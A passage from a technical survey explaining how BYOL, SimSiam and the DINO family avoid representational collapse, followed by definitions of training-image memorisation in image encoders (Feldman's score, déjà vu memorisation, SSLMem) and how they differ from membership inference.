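so the teacher is a moving average of past students. The constant μ starts at 0.996 and rises to 1 by the end of training. At 0.996 the average reaches back about 250 steps, a little less than one epoch at BYOL's batch size of 4,096.

Grill and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 1,000 epochs with the LARS optimiser. The projector and the predictor each have a hidden layer of 4,096 units and an output layer of 256 units. Training took about eight hours on 512 TPU cores. Switching to a ResNet-200 of twice the usual width raised the linear-probe accuracy by 5.3 points, to 79.6%.

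BYOL also depends less than SimCLR on the choice of views. In 300-epoch runs, leaving out the colour changes lowered BYOL's accuracy by 9.1 points and SimCLR's by 22.2. With cropping alone, BYOL still reached 59.4%, compared with 40.3% for SimCLR. Without colour changes, SimCLR can match views by colour alone, whereas BYOL's student has to predict everything in the teacher's output, so it tends to keep features the teacher already has.

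### What SimSiam removes

Grill and colleagues at first believed that the moving average was essential, because BYOL failed when the teacher copied the student at each step. Chen and He (2020) showed in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* that training can work without it. Their method, SimSiam, passes both views through the same backbone and projector. It applies the predictor to one view's output and stops the gradient through the other's, then swaps the two views' roles. Grill and colleagues later got BYOL to work without the moving average too, by raising the predictor's learning rate.

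The table lists what happened when researchers removed parts of either method. The BYOL runs lasted 300 epochs and the SimSiam runs 100.

| Method | Change | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL | None | 72.5% |
| BYOL | No predictor | 0.2% |
| BYOL | Teacher copies the student at each step | 0.3% |
| BYOL | The same, with a faster-learning predictor | 66.5% |
| SimSiam | None | 67.7% |
| SimSiam | Gradient flows through both sides | 0.1% |
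| SimSiam | No predictor | 0.1% |
| SimSiam | Predictor frozen at random weights | 1.5% |
| SimSiam | No batch normalisation in projector and predictor | 34.6% |

An accuracy near 0.1% does not prove collapse, since a network that learns nothing also scores at chance. Chen and He therefore checked whether the outputs varied between images. Without the stopped gradient, the loss fell to its minimum almost at once, and the outputs no longer varied. With the stopped gradient, the standard deviation of each number in the normalised output stayed near 1/√2048, or about 0.022, which is the value expected if the vectors were spread evenly over all directions. Freezing the predictor caused a different failure, in which the loss stayed high and training never converged.

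SimSiam's failure without a predictor follows from the form of its loss, which has two halves. Each half stops the gradient on the side where the other lets it through. Without a predictor, the gradients of the two halves add up to half the ordinary gradient, so stopping the gradient changes only its size. This argument does not cover a one-sided version of the loss, which also failed without a predictor.

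Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values using the batch's mean and spread, is not what prevents collapse. Training without it in the projector and predictor gave poor features, but the outputs still varied. The moving average seems to matter mainly for accuracy in long runs. After 100 epochs, SimSiam scored 68.1% with its best settings and BYOL scored 66.5%, but after 800 epochs BYOL scored 74.3% and SimSiam 71.3%.

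Chen and He suggest that SimSiam alternates between two tasks, much as k-means alternates between assigning points to clusters and moving the cluster centres. The network first learns to match a target vector for each picture, and the target is then updated to the network's average output over all views of that picture. SimSiam uses one random view instead of this average, and the predictor may compensate by learning to predict the average. To test this, they removed the predictor and stored a running average of the outputs for every training picture. The network reached 55.0% accuracy and did not collapse. They say that their account describes what SimSiam optimises but does not explain why it avoids collapse.

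### Why the predictor and the stopped gradient prevent collapse

Grill and colleagues hypothesised that a near-optimal predictor keeps the student from collapsing to a constant output. The best possible predictor outputs the average teacher vector for a given student vector, so the remaining error is the variation in the teacher's output that the student's output doesn't explain. Discarding information from the student's output can never reduce this error, so a constant output would be unstable as long as the predictor stays close to its best. On this view, the teacher changes slowly enough for the predictor to do so.

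*Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (Tian, Chen and Ganguli, 2021) worked out the dynamics for linear networks. A one-dimensional version shows most of the idea. Let each picture be a number *x* with variance 1, and let its two views, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each add independent noise with variance σ². The encoder multiplies its input by a weight *w*, and the predictor multiplies the result by *p*. As in SimSiam, the teacher uses the same weight *w* as the student, so the loss is half the average of $(p\,w\,x_1-w\,x_2)^2$.

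If the gradient flows through both sides, the weight changes according to

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-w\left[(1-p)^2+\sigma^2(1+p^2)\right].$$

The bracket is always positive when the views are noisy, so *w* shrinks to zero whatever the predictor does. Treating $w\,x_2$ as a constant gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=w\,p\left[1-(1+\sigma^2)\,p\right].$$

Now *w* grows whenever *p* lies between 0 and 1/(1 + σ²). The upper limit is the predictor's best value, because when the views are noisy, the best guess is somewhat smaller than the input. Removing the predictor sets *p* = 1, which gives $dw/dt=-\sigma^2w$, so *w* shrinks to zero and the network collapses again.

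For σ² = 1 and *p* = 0.2, the weight grows at a rate of 0.12 with both the stopped gradient and the predictor. It shrinks at a rate of 1.68 without the stopped gradient and at a rate of 1 without the predictor. The predictor also learns, and *p* rises towards 0.5, where *p* and the weight both settle.

Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, makes the outcome depend on the starting point. It gradually ties the size of *w* to that of *p*. After that, with σ² = 1, equal learning rates and a decay rate of 0.04, any *p* below about 0.044 falls to zero and any larger *p* moves towards 0.46. With a decay rate above 0.125, collapse is certain. In practice, some decay helps. On STL-10, a smaller image dataset, BYOL with a linear predictor reached 74.5% with weight decay and 70.6% without.

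The equations also qualify the hypothesis that the predictor should be as good as possible. If *p* jumps to its best value at once, the bracket is zero and *w* never grows. When Tian and colleagues calculated the best linear predictor at every step on STL-10, accuracy after 100 epochs was about 41%, compared with 74% to 75% for a predictor that learned by gradient descent. In Grill and colleagues' test on ImageNet, a linear predictor refitted to every batch gave 52.5% accuracy, so the network avoided collapse but learned mediocre features.

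To extend the argument to many dimensions, Tian and colleagues assume that pictures and view noise spread equally in all directions, that the teacher's weights are a multiple of the student's, and that the predictor is a symmetric matrix. Under certain conditions, the predictor's main directions then line up with those of the student's outputs, and each direction changes separately, following equations like the ones above. A moving-average teacher helps with this alignment but slows training. Early in training, the student's weights grow quickly and the teacher's lag behind, which gives the predictor a low target that rises as the teacher catches up.

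Some of these predictions held in real networks. On STL-10, a symmetric linear predictor scored 75.1% with a moving-average teacher and 36.6% without. The theory implied that the version without a moving average would recover if weight decay applied only to the predictor. With that change, it reached 71.1%. Tian and colleagues also built DirectPred, which calculates the predictor from the main directions of its inputs. After 300 epochs on ImageNet, it scored 72.4%, compared with 69.9% for a learned linear predictor and 72.5% for BYOL's usual two-layer one. A follow-up, *Towards Demystifying Representation Learning with Non-contrastive Self-supervision* (2021), set the predictor equal to the correlation matrix of its inputs. This simpler method did better than DirectPred on small image datasets.

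The analysis assumes a linear network, but real backbones are non-linear, and BYOL's predictor has a wide non-linear hidden layer. For that layer, Tian and colleagues offer only the intuition that many units give many starting directions, some of which happen to be well aligned. Images also enter the equations only through their variances, so the theory can predict whether the outputs stay varied, but not what a network stores about a particular image.

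Another explanation applies to SimSiam's non-linear predictor. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) splits the gradient into parts and finds one that pushes the outputs away from their average. In a mirrored version of SimSiam, which does collapse, the matching part strengthens the collapse. The explanation fits the experiments but rests on a conjecture about how such a part affects training.

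### DINO's algorithm

Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, kept BYOL's moving-average teacher and dropped the predictor. DINO's projector ends in 65,536 scores, which a softmax function converts into probabilities that add up to 1. The student thus sorts each view into categories, as a classifier would, but the categories have no names and their meaning emerges during training. Each training step works as follows:

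1. Cut two large crops and several small ones from each picture, and change their colours as in BYOL.
2. Pass the large crops through the teacher and all the crops through the student.
3. Subtract a vector *c*, the centre, from the teacher's scores, divide by a low temperature $\tau_t$ and apply the softmax to get $P_t$. Divide the student's scores by $\tau_s=0.1$ and apply the softmax to get $P_s$.
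4. For each large crop in the teacher and every other crop in the student, compute the cross-entropy $-\sum_k P_t^{(k)}\log P_s^{(k)}$, and add these up.
5. Update the student by gradient descent, then move the teacher towards the student. Move *c* towards the teacher's average scores for the batch.

DINO's large crops cover at least 32% of the picture by default, and its small crops cover between 5% and 32%, according to *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026). With two large crops and eight small ones, there are 18 comparisons per picture, 16 of which match a small crop to a large one. The network is therefore trained to put a patch of water in the same categories as a crop showing most of the swan photograph. Although this could encourage memorisation, Meehan and colleagues later measured less of it in DINO than in VICReg.

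Suppose there are only three categories and the teacher's scores for a crop are (0.30, 0.20, 0.10). At a temperature of 0.04, the softmax gives about (0.92, 0.08, 0.01). If the centre is (0.20, 0.10, 0.10), subtracting it leaves (0.10, 0.10, 0.00), and the softmax gives about (0.48, 0.48, 0.04). Category 1 loses its lead over category 2 because it has the same 0.10 lead on average, so the lead carried no information about this crop.

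If the student's probabilities for another crop are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the cross-entropy is 0.915. Of this, 0.833 is the entropy of the teacher's distribution, a measure of its spread, which the student cannot reduce. The other 0.082 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which comes from the difference between the student's and teacher's distributions.

### Two opposite kinds of collapse

DINO can collapse by putting every picture into one category or by giving every category the same probability. Centring prevents the first kind of collapse, and sharpening, which means using a low teacher temperature, prevents the second.

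Suppose there is no centring and one category happens to score 0.1 higher than the next for most pictures. At a temperature of 0.04, the softmax makes that category about 12 times as probable as the next. The student learns to favour it, the teacher follows the student, and the lead grows until the network assigns every picture to that category. Centring prevents this because a lead that all pictures share becomes part of the centre, which is then subtracted.

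Centring alone causes the opposite problem. When the outputs vary little, all the centred scores are close to zero, so the teacher's distribution is almost uniform and the student can match it by giving the same output for every picture. A low teacher temperature magnifies the small differences that remain. If a picture's score for one category is 0.01 above the centre, the teacher's odds for that category against an average one are 1.28 to 1. A student with the same centred scores would give odds of only 1.11 to 1 because its temperature is higher, at 0.1, so it has to widen the gap between its scores to match the teacher.

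Caron and colleagues removed centring and sharpening in turn and tracked the two parts of the cross-entropy, the entropy and the divergence. The divergence fell to zero in both cases, which they take as a sign of constant output. Without centring, the entropy also fell to zero, so one category had all the probability. Without sharpening, the entropy rose to its value for a uniform distribution, which is the logarithm of the number of categories (about 11.1 for 65,536).

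Even with this balance, DINO's training collapsed when the teacher's temperature was above 0.06 from the start, although it could rise to 0.07 after starting at 0.04. Training also collapsed when the centre changed too slowly, keeping 99.9% of its old value at each step. DINO also needs a teacher that differs from the current student. Nearest-neighbour accuracy was 0.1% when the teacher copied the student at every step or used its weights from one step earlier. Accuracy was 66.6% with the student's weights from the previous epoch and 72.8% with the moving average of its weights.

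Caron and colleagues also tried these parts in BYOL, using a small transformer. BYOL collapsed without its predictor, but replacing both the predictor and batch normalisation with centring brought it back to 52.6%. Adding a predictor to DINO made almost no difference. The two methods thus prevent collapse in different ways, and DINO does not need BYOL's predictor.

### DINO's recipe and results in 2021

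The standard DINO run trains a ViT-S/16, a small transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, on ImageNet. It uses the AdamW optimiser and batches of 1,024 images on 16 GPUs. The learning rate rises to 0.002 over the first 10 epochs and then falls along a cosine curve, while the weight decay increases from 0.04 to 0.4. The teacher's temperature rises from 0.04 to 0.07 over the first 30 epochs. DINO uses no batch normalisation when its backbone is a transformer.

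| Method | Backbone | Linear probe | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | ResNet-50 | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| DINO | ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 67.5% |
| BYOL | ViT-S/16 | 71.4% | 66.6% |
| DINO | ViT-S/16 | 77.0% | 74.5% |
| DINO | ViT-B/16 | 78.2% | 76.1% |
| DINO | ViT-S/8 | 79.7% | 78.3% |
| DINO | ViT-B/8 | 80.1% | 77.4% |

DINO's advantage depends heavily on the backbone. When Caron and colleagues trained each method for 300 epochs on a ResNet-50, DINO scored 74.5% with a linear probe and BYOL scored 72.7%. Their nearest-neighbour scores were almost level, at 65.6% and 65.4%. On the small transformer, DINO led BYOL by more than six points in the nearest-neighbour test. Comparing a DINO transformer with another method's ResNet-50 therefore mixes the effect of the loss with that of the architecture, especially in nearest-neighbour tests.

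Adding the small crops gives higher accuracy in less training time. A ViT-S/16 trained with only two large crops reached 72.5% after 46 hours on two eight-GPU machines. With ten small crops added, it reached 74.6% in 24 hours and 76.1% in three days.

Caron and colleagues also found that DINO's transformers locate objects without being trained to. They kept the patches that received most of the network's attention and compared them with hand-drawn outlines. The overlap score was 45.9 for DINO and 27.3 for the same transformer trained with labels. DINO scored 45.1 without the small crops, so this ability does not depend on them. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of the method, notes that convolutional networks do not show this ability.

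DINO's features also distinguish individual pictures. In a test of finding blurred, altered or reprinted copies of photographs, a DINO ViT-B/8 scored 85.5, while a network built for this kind of retrieval scored 82.5. The photographs were separate from the training data, so the score reflects a general ability to tell pictures apart. A measure of memorisation has to allow for this ability, because a vector can closely identify a photograph the network has never trained on.

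### DINOv2: more losses and cleaner data

DINO was trained on ImageNet, a set of pictures that people had already chosen and sorted. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) wanted features that work for almost any task, which required far more pictures and a larger network. They built on iBOT, which adds a second loss to DINO for individual patches. This loss trains the student to match the teacher's category probabilities for patches shown only to the teacher. Removing it lowered the score for segmentation, which labels every pixel, from 47.1 to 44.2.

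DINOv2 also includes a regulariser called KoLeo, which spreads the vectors of a batch apart:

$$L_{\text{KoLeo}}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the distance from vector *i* to its nearest neighbour in the batch. Halving that distance always adds the same amount to the loss, so the push grows stronger as two vectors approach each other. KoLeo thus brings back some of the repulsion between pictures that BYOL had dropped. It raised the score for finding photographs of the same landmark from 55.6 to 63.9 and improved ImageNet accuracy by half a point.

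DINOv2 replaces centring with the Sinkhorn–Knopp procedure, which comes from an earlier clustering method. The procedure repeatedly rescales the teacher's probabilities so that every category receives the same total weight across the batch. Oquab and colleagues found that the change had no effect on accuracy. In Caron and colleagues' experiments, however, Sinkhorn–Knopp prevented collapse even without a moving-average teacher, where centring failed.

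The training data came from 1.2 billion web images. Oquab and colleagues used copy-detection software to remove near-duplicates and any images close to those in their benchmarks' test sets. They then selected images that resembled those in existing collections. For each picture in a large collection, such as ImageNet, they usually retrieved the four most similar web images, comparing them by vectors from an encoder trained without labels. The resulting dataset, LVD-142M, contains 142 million images, including the ImageNet training set.

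To measure the benefit of selecting images, they trained the same network on 142 million random images from the web source. ImageNet accuracy was 83.3% with the random images and 85.8% with the selected ones. The gap was much wider on a collection of plant and animal species, where accuracy was 68.0% with the random images and 82.3% with the selected ones. The random images were slightly better for segmentation.

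The largest DINOv2 network has 1.1 billion parameters and reached 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe, slightly above the 86.2% of OpenCLIP, which learned from images with captions. The smaller versions learned from the large network, which served as a fixed teacher. A student with about 300 million parameters reached 86.3% this way and 84.5% when trained from scratch.

### DINOv3: scale and Gram anchoring

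For DINOv3, released in August 2025, Siméoni and colleagues started from about 17 billion public Instagram images. They grouped these by their DINOv2 vectors, first into 200 million clusters and then in four further stages into 25,000, and sampled evenly across the groups so that common subjects would not dominate. This gave 1.689 billion images. As in DINOv2, they added images similar to those in existing collections, along with several public datasets, including ImageNet. In shorter test runs, training on the full mixture gave 87.2% on ImageNet, compared with 84.8% for the raw pool. For finding landmarks, the full mixture scored 85.9 and the raw pool 63.3.

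In this mixture, one batch in ten contains only ImageNet pictures. With batches of 4,096 and a million training steps, each ImageNet picture appears more than 300 times. The other batches add up to about 3.7 billion draws from more than 1.7 billion pictures, so a typical picture from outside ImageNet appears about twice. A memorisation test that uses ImageNet pictures would therefore cover the most heavily repeated part of DINOv3's training data.

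The loss is nearly the same as DINOv2's, but the network has 6.7 billion parameters. After a short warm-up, the learning rate, weight decay and teacher averaging rate stay constant, so training can continue for as long as the features improve. ImageNet accuracy kept rising during long training, but segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps. The patch vectors were becoming more similar to the vector for the whole image and to the vectors for unrelated patches.

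Siméoni and colleagues fixed this with Gram anchoring. For an image with *P* patches, they put the patch vectors, scaled to length 1, into the rows of a matrix *X*. The product $XX^T$, known as the Gram matrix, then contains the similarity of every pair of patches. The additional loss compares the student's Gram matrix with that of a teacher from early in training, when the patches were still distinct:

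$$L_{\text{Gram}}=\left\lVert X_SX_S^T-X_GX_G^T\right\rVert_F^2.$$

Rotating all the patch vectors together changes no similarities, so the features can continue to develop while the pattern of similarities stays in place.

The new loss starts only after a million training steps and brings clear gains within another 10,000. The score on the ADE20k segmentation benchmark rose from 50.3 to 53.6, and to 55.7 when the early teacher processed the images at twice the resolution, which gives smoother patch features. ImageNet accuracy fell from 88.2% to 88.0%. A teacher from the millionth step worked less well because its patch features had already become less distinct. The finished model scored 55.9 on ADE20k, compared with 49.5 for DINOv2.

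The compressed versions, with 21 million to about 800 million parameters, learned from the large model as a fixed teacher and did not need Gram anchoring. Work from the summer and autumn of 2026 still builds on DINOv3. *UltraBench 2* uses four of the smaller versions as general-purpose baselines for medical ultrasound. *GramLoop* refines DINOv3's features on unfamiliar images without further training, and uses similarities between the model's patches to decide when to do so.

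Some methods outside the DINO family also still use a moving-average teacher, though LeJEPA does not. In I-JEPA, the student sees part of an image and predicts the teacher's vectors for the hidden parts, without needing colour changes or matched crops. Its 2026 extension by Giakoumoglou and colleagues still stops the gradient at the teacher and raises the averaging constant from 0.996 to 1, as BYOL did six years earlier.

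## What it means for an encoder to memorise an image

An image encoder outputs only vectors, so it cannot reproduce a training image the way a language model can reproduce training text, but it can still retain information about the image. For example, it may link a patch of water to the particular swan in the same photograph, or place different views of one photograph unusually close together. Researchers have defined memorisation in both ways, comparing the trained encoder with an estimate of what would be possible without training on that image.

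### Feldman's definition for classifiers

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, introduced this comparison for classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures. For a picture $x_i$ with label $y_i$ in a training set $S$, the memorisation score is

$$\mathrm{mem}(x_i)=\Pr\big[h_S(x_i)=y_i\big]-\Pr\big[h_{S\setminus x_i}(x_i)=y_i\big].$$

Here $h_S$ is a classifier trained on the whole set, and $h_{S\setminus x_i}$ is one trained without the picture. The score uses probabilities because every training run starts from different random weights. If 95% of the classifiers trained with a picture label it correctly, and 20% of those trained without it do, the score is 0.75. Feldman suggests calling a label memorised when its score exceeds a fixed level such as 0.5. A typical photograph of a cat scores close to zero, because the classifier can learn its label from the other cat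 photographs. A mislabelled photograph scores high if the classifier fits it, because the classifier can't learn the wrong label from the rest of the data.

The average score over the training set is the difference between a classifier's accuracy on training pictures and its accuracy on new ones. This is because the first probability averages to the accuracy on training pictures, and the second to the accuracy on pictures left out of training, which on average equals the accuracy on new pictures. A classifier that gets 100% of its training pictures right and 70% of new ones therefore has an average score of about 0.3.

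Feldman also proved that accurate classifiers sometimes have to memorise. Suppose a training set of *n* pictures includes a single photograph of an unusual kind of bird. If about one picture in *n* shows that kind, remembering the photograph's label helps with future pictures, but if the kind is far rarer, the label is almost useless. A classifier cannot tell which is true from one photograph, so the best strategy is to memorise the label. One of Feldman's examples has 50,000 kinds of picture, a few common and most rare, and 50,000 training pictures. About 17% of the training pictures are the only one of their kind, and a classifier that does not fit them loses about seven percentage points of accuracy.

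Estimating the score directly would require separate training runs for every picture, or about five million runs for 50,000 pictures and a standard deviation of 0.1. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of ImageNet. For each picture, they could then compare the roughly 600 networks trained without it to the other 1,400. About 32% of ImageNet pictures scored 0.3 or more. Removing these pictures from the training set lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random pictures.

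Another method, which needed less compute, trained the whole network once and then retrained only its last layer on each subset. It failed completely to detect the memorised images. Most of the memorisation therefore happens in the layers before the last one, which self-supervised methods also train.

Feldman's score cannot be applied directly to self-supervised encoders because it needs a label to predict. A linear probe could predict labels from the encoder's features, but the probe might memorise some of its own training images, and the score would cover only one use of the features. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (Wang, Kaleem and colleagues, 2024) points out that many uses, such as segmentation, have no single label per image. Training losses cannot be compared across methods either, because each method uses a different loss.

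### Recovering the object from the background

Meehan and colleagues define memorisation using a hidden part of the picture instead of a label. A model shows what they call déjà vu memorisation when it retains information so specific to one training image that someone can recover aspects of the image from a part that does not contain them. The recovered aspect, which may be the object's category, colour, shape or position, must also go beyond what correlations in the data would reveal. In one of their examples, background crops from photographs of badgers yielded pictures of the right species, European or American, although ImageNet's labels do not distinguish the two.

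The condition about correlations rules out good guesses. For the photograph of a black swan on a lake, the relevant probability is

$$p_{\text{corr}}=\Pr_{A\sim\mathcal P}\big(\text{object}(A)=\text{black swan}\;\big|\;\text{crop}(A)=\text{water}\big),$$

where *A* is a random picture from the data distribution $\mathcal P$. If black swans were the only animals that appeared on water, this probability would be high, and naming the swan would require no memory of the photograph. But water also appears with ducks, pelicans and otters. Meehan and colleagues could reconstruct a black swan from a training crop that showed only water. When they applied the same procedure to a photograph outside the training set, the crop revealed only that the object was probably some kind of waterbird.

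Two photographs of dams show the same contrast within one class. The background crop from the first includes a concrete structure that often appears next to dams, and SimCLR placed this crop near other pictures of dams even when it had not trained on the photograph. The background crop from the second shows only water. SimCLR placed it near dams when it had trained on that photograph, and near sea turtles and submarines when it had not.

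### Two formal versions

Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, give two formal definitions. They split a training image *z* into a background *v* and an object label *t*. A predictor *h* reads the encoder's vector for *v* and outputs an object. Under the déjà vu definition, the encoder *f* has memorised the image if

$$h(f,v)=t\quad\text{while}\quad \arg\max_{t'}\mu(t'\mid v)\neq t,$$

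where $\mu(t'\mid v)$ is the probability of object *t′* given that background. The comparison is thus with the best guess that anyone could make from the data distribution. Their stability-based definition, adapted from Feldman's, compares the encoder with one trained on the same dataset *D* without the image:

$$h(f_D,v)=t\quad\text{while}\quad h(f_{D\setminus z},v)\neq t.$$

Suppose that photographs with patches of water like the one in the swan photograph show a duck 50% of the time, a pelican 30% and a black swan 20%. The best guess from the water alone is a duck. If the encoder's vector leads to the answer "black swan", the image counts as memorised under the déjà vu definition. Under the stability-based definition, it counts only if an encoder trained without the photograph leads to a different answer.

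Both definitions require only that a suitable *h* exist. Taken literally, this makes the déjà vu definition too easy to satisfy, since *h* could return "black swan" for every picture. A useful test has to fix *h* in advance, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues use nearest-neighbour classification. Even then, a predictor that picked objects at random with the probabilities above would identify the swan one time in five, and each lucky success would count as déjà vu memorisation.

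Kokhlikyan and colleagues expect the two definitions to give similar rates of memorisation. An image can meet the déjà vu definition only if the best guess is wrong. On new images, the best guess is wrong no more often than *h* is, so the déjà vu rate cannot exceed the generalisation error of *h*. The researchers equate the stability-based rate with the leave-one-out error, which is how often *h* is wrong about images the encoder has not trained on. Classical learning theory predicts that the leave-one-out error is close to the generalisation error.

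However, the leave-one-out error includes images whose object *h* gets wrong even after the encoder has trained on them, and those images do not count as memorised. Both errors are therefore only upper limits on the rates, and two rates can differ while staying below the same limit. Suppose the encoder reveals the object for 40% of its training images, the best guess is right for 25%, and an encoder trained without the image is right for 10%, with each group contained in the one before. The déjà vu rate is then 15% (40% − 25%) and the stability-based rate is 30% (40% − 10%). The two rates converge as the encoder trained without the image approaches the best possible guess, which is more likely with a large training set.

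The definitions can also give different results for individual images, as Kokhlikyan and colleagues acknowledge. In practice, nobody knows the true probabilities μ, so researchers estimate the best guess with a reference model. Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared three self-supervised encoders and three classifiers as reference models. The six models had broadly similar overall accuracies but agreed on only about 40% of the images. An overall rate of memorisation is therefore more reliable than a judgement about a single image.

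### SSLMem: comparing how closely views agree

Wang and colleagues keep Feldman's comparison but replace the correct label with agreement between views. Their score, SSLMem, is

$$m(x)=\mathop{\mathbb E}_{g\sim\mathcal A(S\setminus x)}\;\mathop{\mathbb E}_{x',x''\sim\mathrm{Aug}(x)}\big[d(g(x'),g(x''))\big]-\mathop{\mathbb E}_{f\sim\mathcal A(S)}\;\mathop{\mathbb E}_{x',x''\sim\mathrm{Aug}(x)}\big[d(f(x'),f(x''))\big].$$

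Here $\mathcal A$ is the training method, $S$ is the training set, *x′* and *x″* are two random views of the image *x*, and *d* is the distance between their vectors. The encoders *f* were trained on the image, and the encoders *g* were not. The score is the average distance under *g* minus the average distance under *f*, so it is positive when training on the image has brought its views closer together.

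For example, suppose we have one encoder of each kind, both producing vectors of two numbers, and two views of the swan photograph, one showing water and the other the bird's neck. If *g* gives (1, 0) for the water and (0.6, 0.8) for the neck, the distance between them is √(0.4² + 0.8²), or about 0.89. If *f* gives (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28), the distance is about 0.28. The score is 0.89 − 0.28 = 0.61.

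An image can score low even when *f* places its views close together. If the views of a plain photograph of the sky are 0.06 apart under *g* and 0.05 apart under *f*, the score is only 0.01, although *f* aligns the sky's views much more closely than the swan's. SSLMem therefore measures the effect of training on an image, while the distance under *f* alone also depends on how easy the image's views are to align.

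SSLMem needs no labels and does not depend on cropping, so it also works for MAE. It has no threshold, because Wang and colleagues regard memorisation as a matter of degree. However, a high score does not show what the encoder has stored. The encoder may have linked the swan to the water, or it may only have learned to ignore colour changes in this particular photograph.

Wang and colleagues also compared SSLMem with Feldman's approach on networks trained with labels on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They scored 5,000 pictures by SSLMem and by Feldman's measure, the change in the classifier's output. Of the 200 pictures with the highest scores on each measure, 44% were the same, compared with 4% expected by chance, so the measures are clearly related but not equivalent.

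*MultiMem* (Wang, Boenisch and colleagues, 2026) extends the leave-one-out comparison to models that handle several kinds of data, such as pictures, text, sound and video. It replaces the distance between views with a measure of how well the vectors for one item's picture, text and sound agree with each other, relative to their agreement with unrelated items.

### The definitions on five hard cases

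The table applies the three definitions of memorisation for encoders to the same cases. The entries in the déjà vu and stability-based columns are for the case where the hidden part is the object's category.

| Case | Déjà vu definition | Stability-based definition | SSLMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A black swan behind a patch of water | Memorised, if another object is likelier there | Memorised, if an encoder trained without the image misses the swan | High, if training on the image brings its views much closer |
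| A basketball player who gives away the ball | Not memorised | Not memorised | Usually low |
| An easy image that any encoder aligns well | Not memorised, if the background gives the object away | Not memorised, if the other encoder also finds the object | Near zero |
| An image with a near-duplicate in the training set | Memorised, if the best guess is wrong | Usually not memorised | Near zero |
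| An association stored only in the projector | Memorised at the projector, not at the backbone | Memorised at the projector, not at the backbone | Not detected |

Whether the swan photograph counts as memorised depends on the rest of the data. If every photograph of water in the collection showed a black swan, neither the déjà vu definition nor the stability-based one would count this one as memorised, even if the encoder had stored it.

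Meehan and colleagues illustrate correlation with a crop that shows a basketball player, from which a basketball is the obvious guess whether or not the photograph was in the training set. If an encoder had stored every detail of the photograph, a test of the object's category could not detect this either, but a test of something less predictable, such as the ball's colour, might. SSLMem is usually low here because the encoder has already learned from other photographs to place players near balls, but it can rise if training on this photograph brings the photograph's views closer still.

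Wang and colleagues attribute the low SSLMem scores of easy images to overlapping views. Suppose training brings any two views of a training image within a distance *c* of each other. An image left out of training may still have views that coincide with views of the training images. If a chain of *b* training images connects any two of its views, those views are at most *bc* apart. With *c* = 0.1 and *b* = 3, the distance under *g* is at most 0.3, so the score cannot exceed 0.3. This limit does not apply to an outlier whose views overlap with those of no other image, and Wang and colleagues found that atypical images tend to score higher. However, high agreement between views does not guarantee that the object can be inferred from the background. For example, any encoder may align the views of a blue sky without making it possible to infer that there is a small kite in one corner.

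The definitions disagree most about near-duplicates. Suppose the training set contains two copies of the swan photograph with slightly different borders. If researchers remove one, the encoder can still learn the link between water and swan from the other. The stability-based definition and SSLMem then show almost no memorisation for either copy, although removing both might change the result completely. Under the déjà vu definition, the photograph still counts as memorised, because two copies in a large collection hardly change the best guess. Repeating the same file over many epochs does not cause this problem, since leaving out the image removes every repetition.

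Studies of language models suggest that this matters in practice. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses a score like Feldman's and reports near-duplicate texts among the low-scoring examples, even after a cleaning step that removed about 3% of the examples. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) explains that, as with the two swan photographs, an example's near-duplicates are likely to be in the training data even when the example itself is not, so the measured effect of adding it is smaller.

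The amount of memorisation measured can depend on which layer is tested. The formal déjà vu and stability-based definitions do not specify a layer, so *h* can read either the projector's output or the backbone's. Meehan and colleagues found that VICReg's déjà vu memorisation was strong at the projector's output and almost zero at the backbone's, while SimCLR showed similar amounts at both. SSLMem uses the full output of the encoder without its projector, so it can miss an association that the déjà vu test detects at the projector. A difference between SSLMem and a déjà vu score may therefore come from the choice of layer as well as from the definition.

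### How membership inference differs

Membership inference means deciding whether a given image was in a model's training set. A successful attack shows that the model retained something about the image, but not what it retained. EncoderMI, an attack from 2021, relies on the tendency of an encoder to produce more similar embeddings for views of a training image than for views of other images. In the swan example, an attacker might measure a distance of 0.28, where unfamiliar photographs usually give about 0.9, and conclude that the encoder was trained on this one. The attacker needs the whole photograph to make the views and so already knows that it shows a swan, whereas déjà vu memorisation lets someone who has only the water learn about the swan.

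SSLMem is closer to membership inference, because it also relies on agreement between views. But membership inference gives a yes-or-no answer about one trained encoder, whereas SSLMem describes how strongly a training method tends to memorise an image. An attacker who looks only at the distance between views under one encoder can also mistake an easy image for a training image. In the earlier example, the sky's views were only 0.06 apart under the encoder that had never trained on it.

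Work on language models shows that being able to detect that a text was in the training data does not imply being able to extract it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes that extracting a text proves it was in the training data, but that a text can be in the training data without being extractable. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), the attacks identified training texts better than chance, but none of the correctly identified texts could be extracted with meaningful probability.

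Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can change the trained model, so it restricts both membership inference and memorisation. Feldman showed that a classifier with privacy parameters ε and δ has a memorisation score of at most $e^{\varepsilon}-1+\delta$. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no label can score above about 0.105. This guarantee applies to one example at a time and weakens when several near-duplicates carry the same information.

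## The two-model déjà vu test and its ranking of the methods

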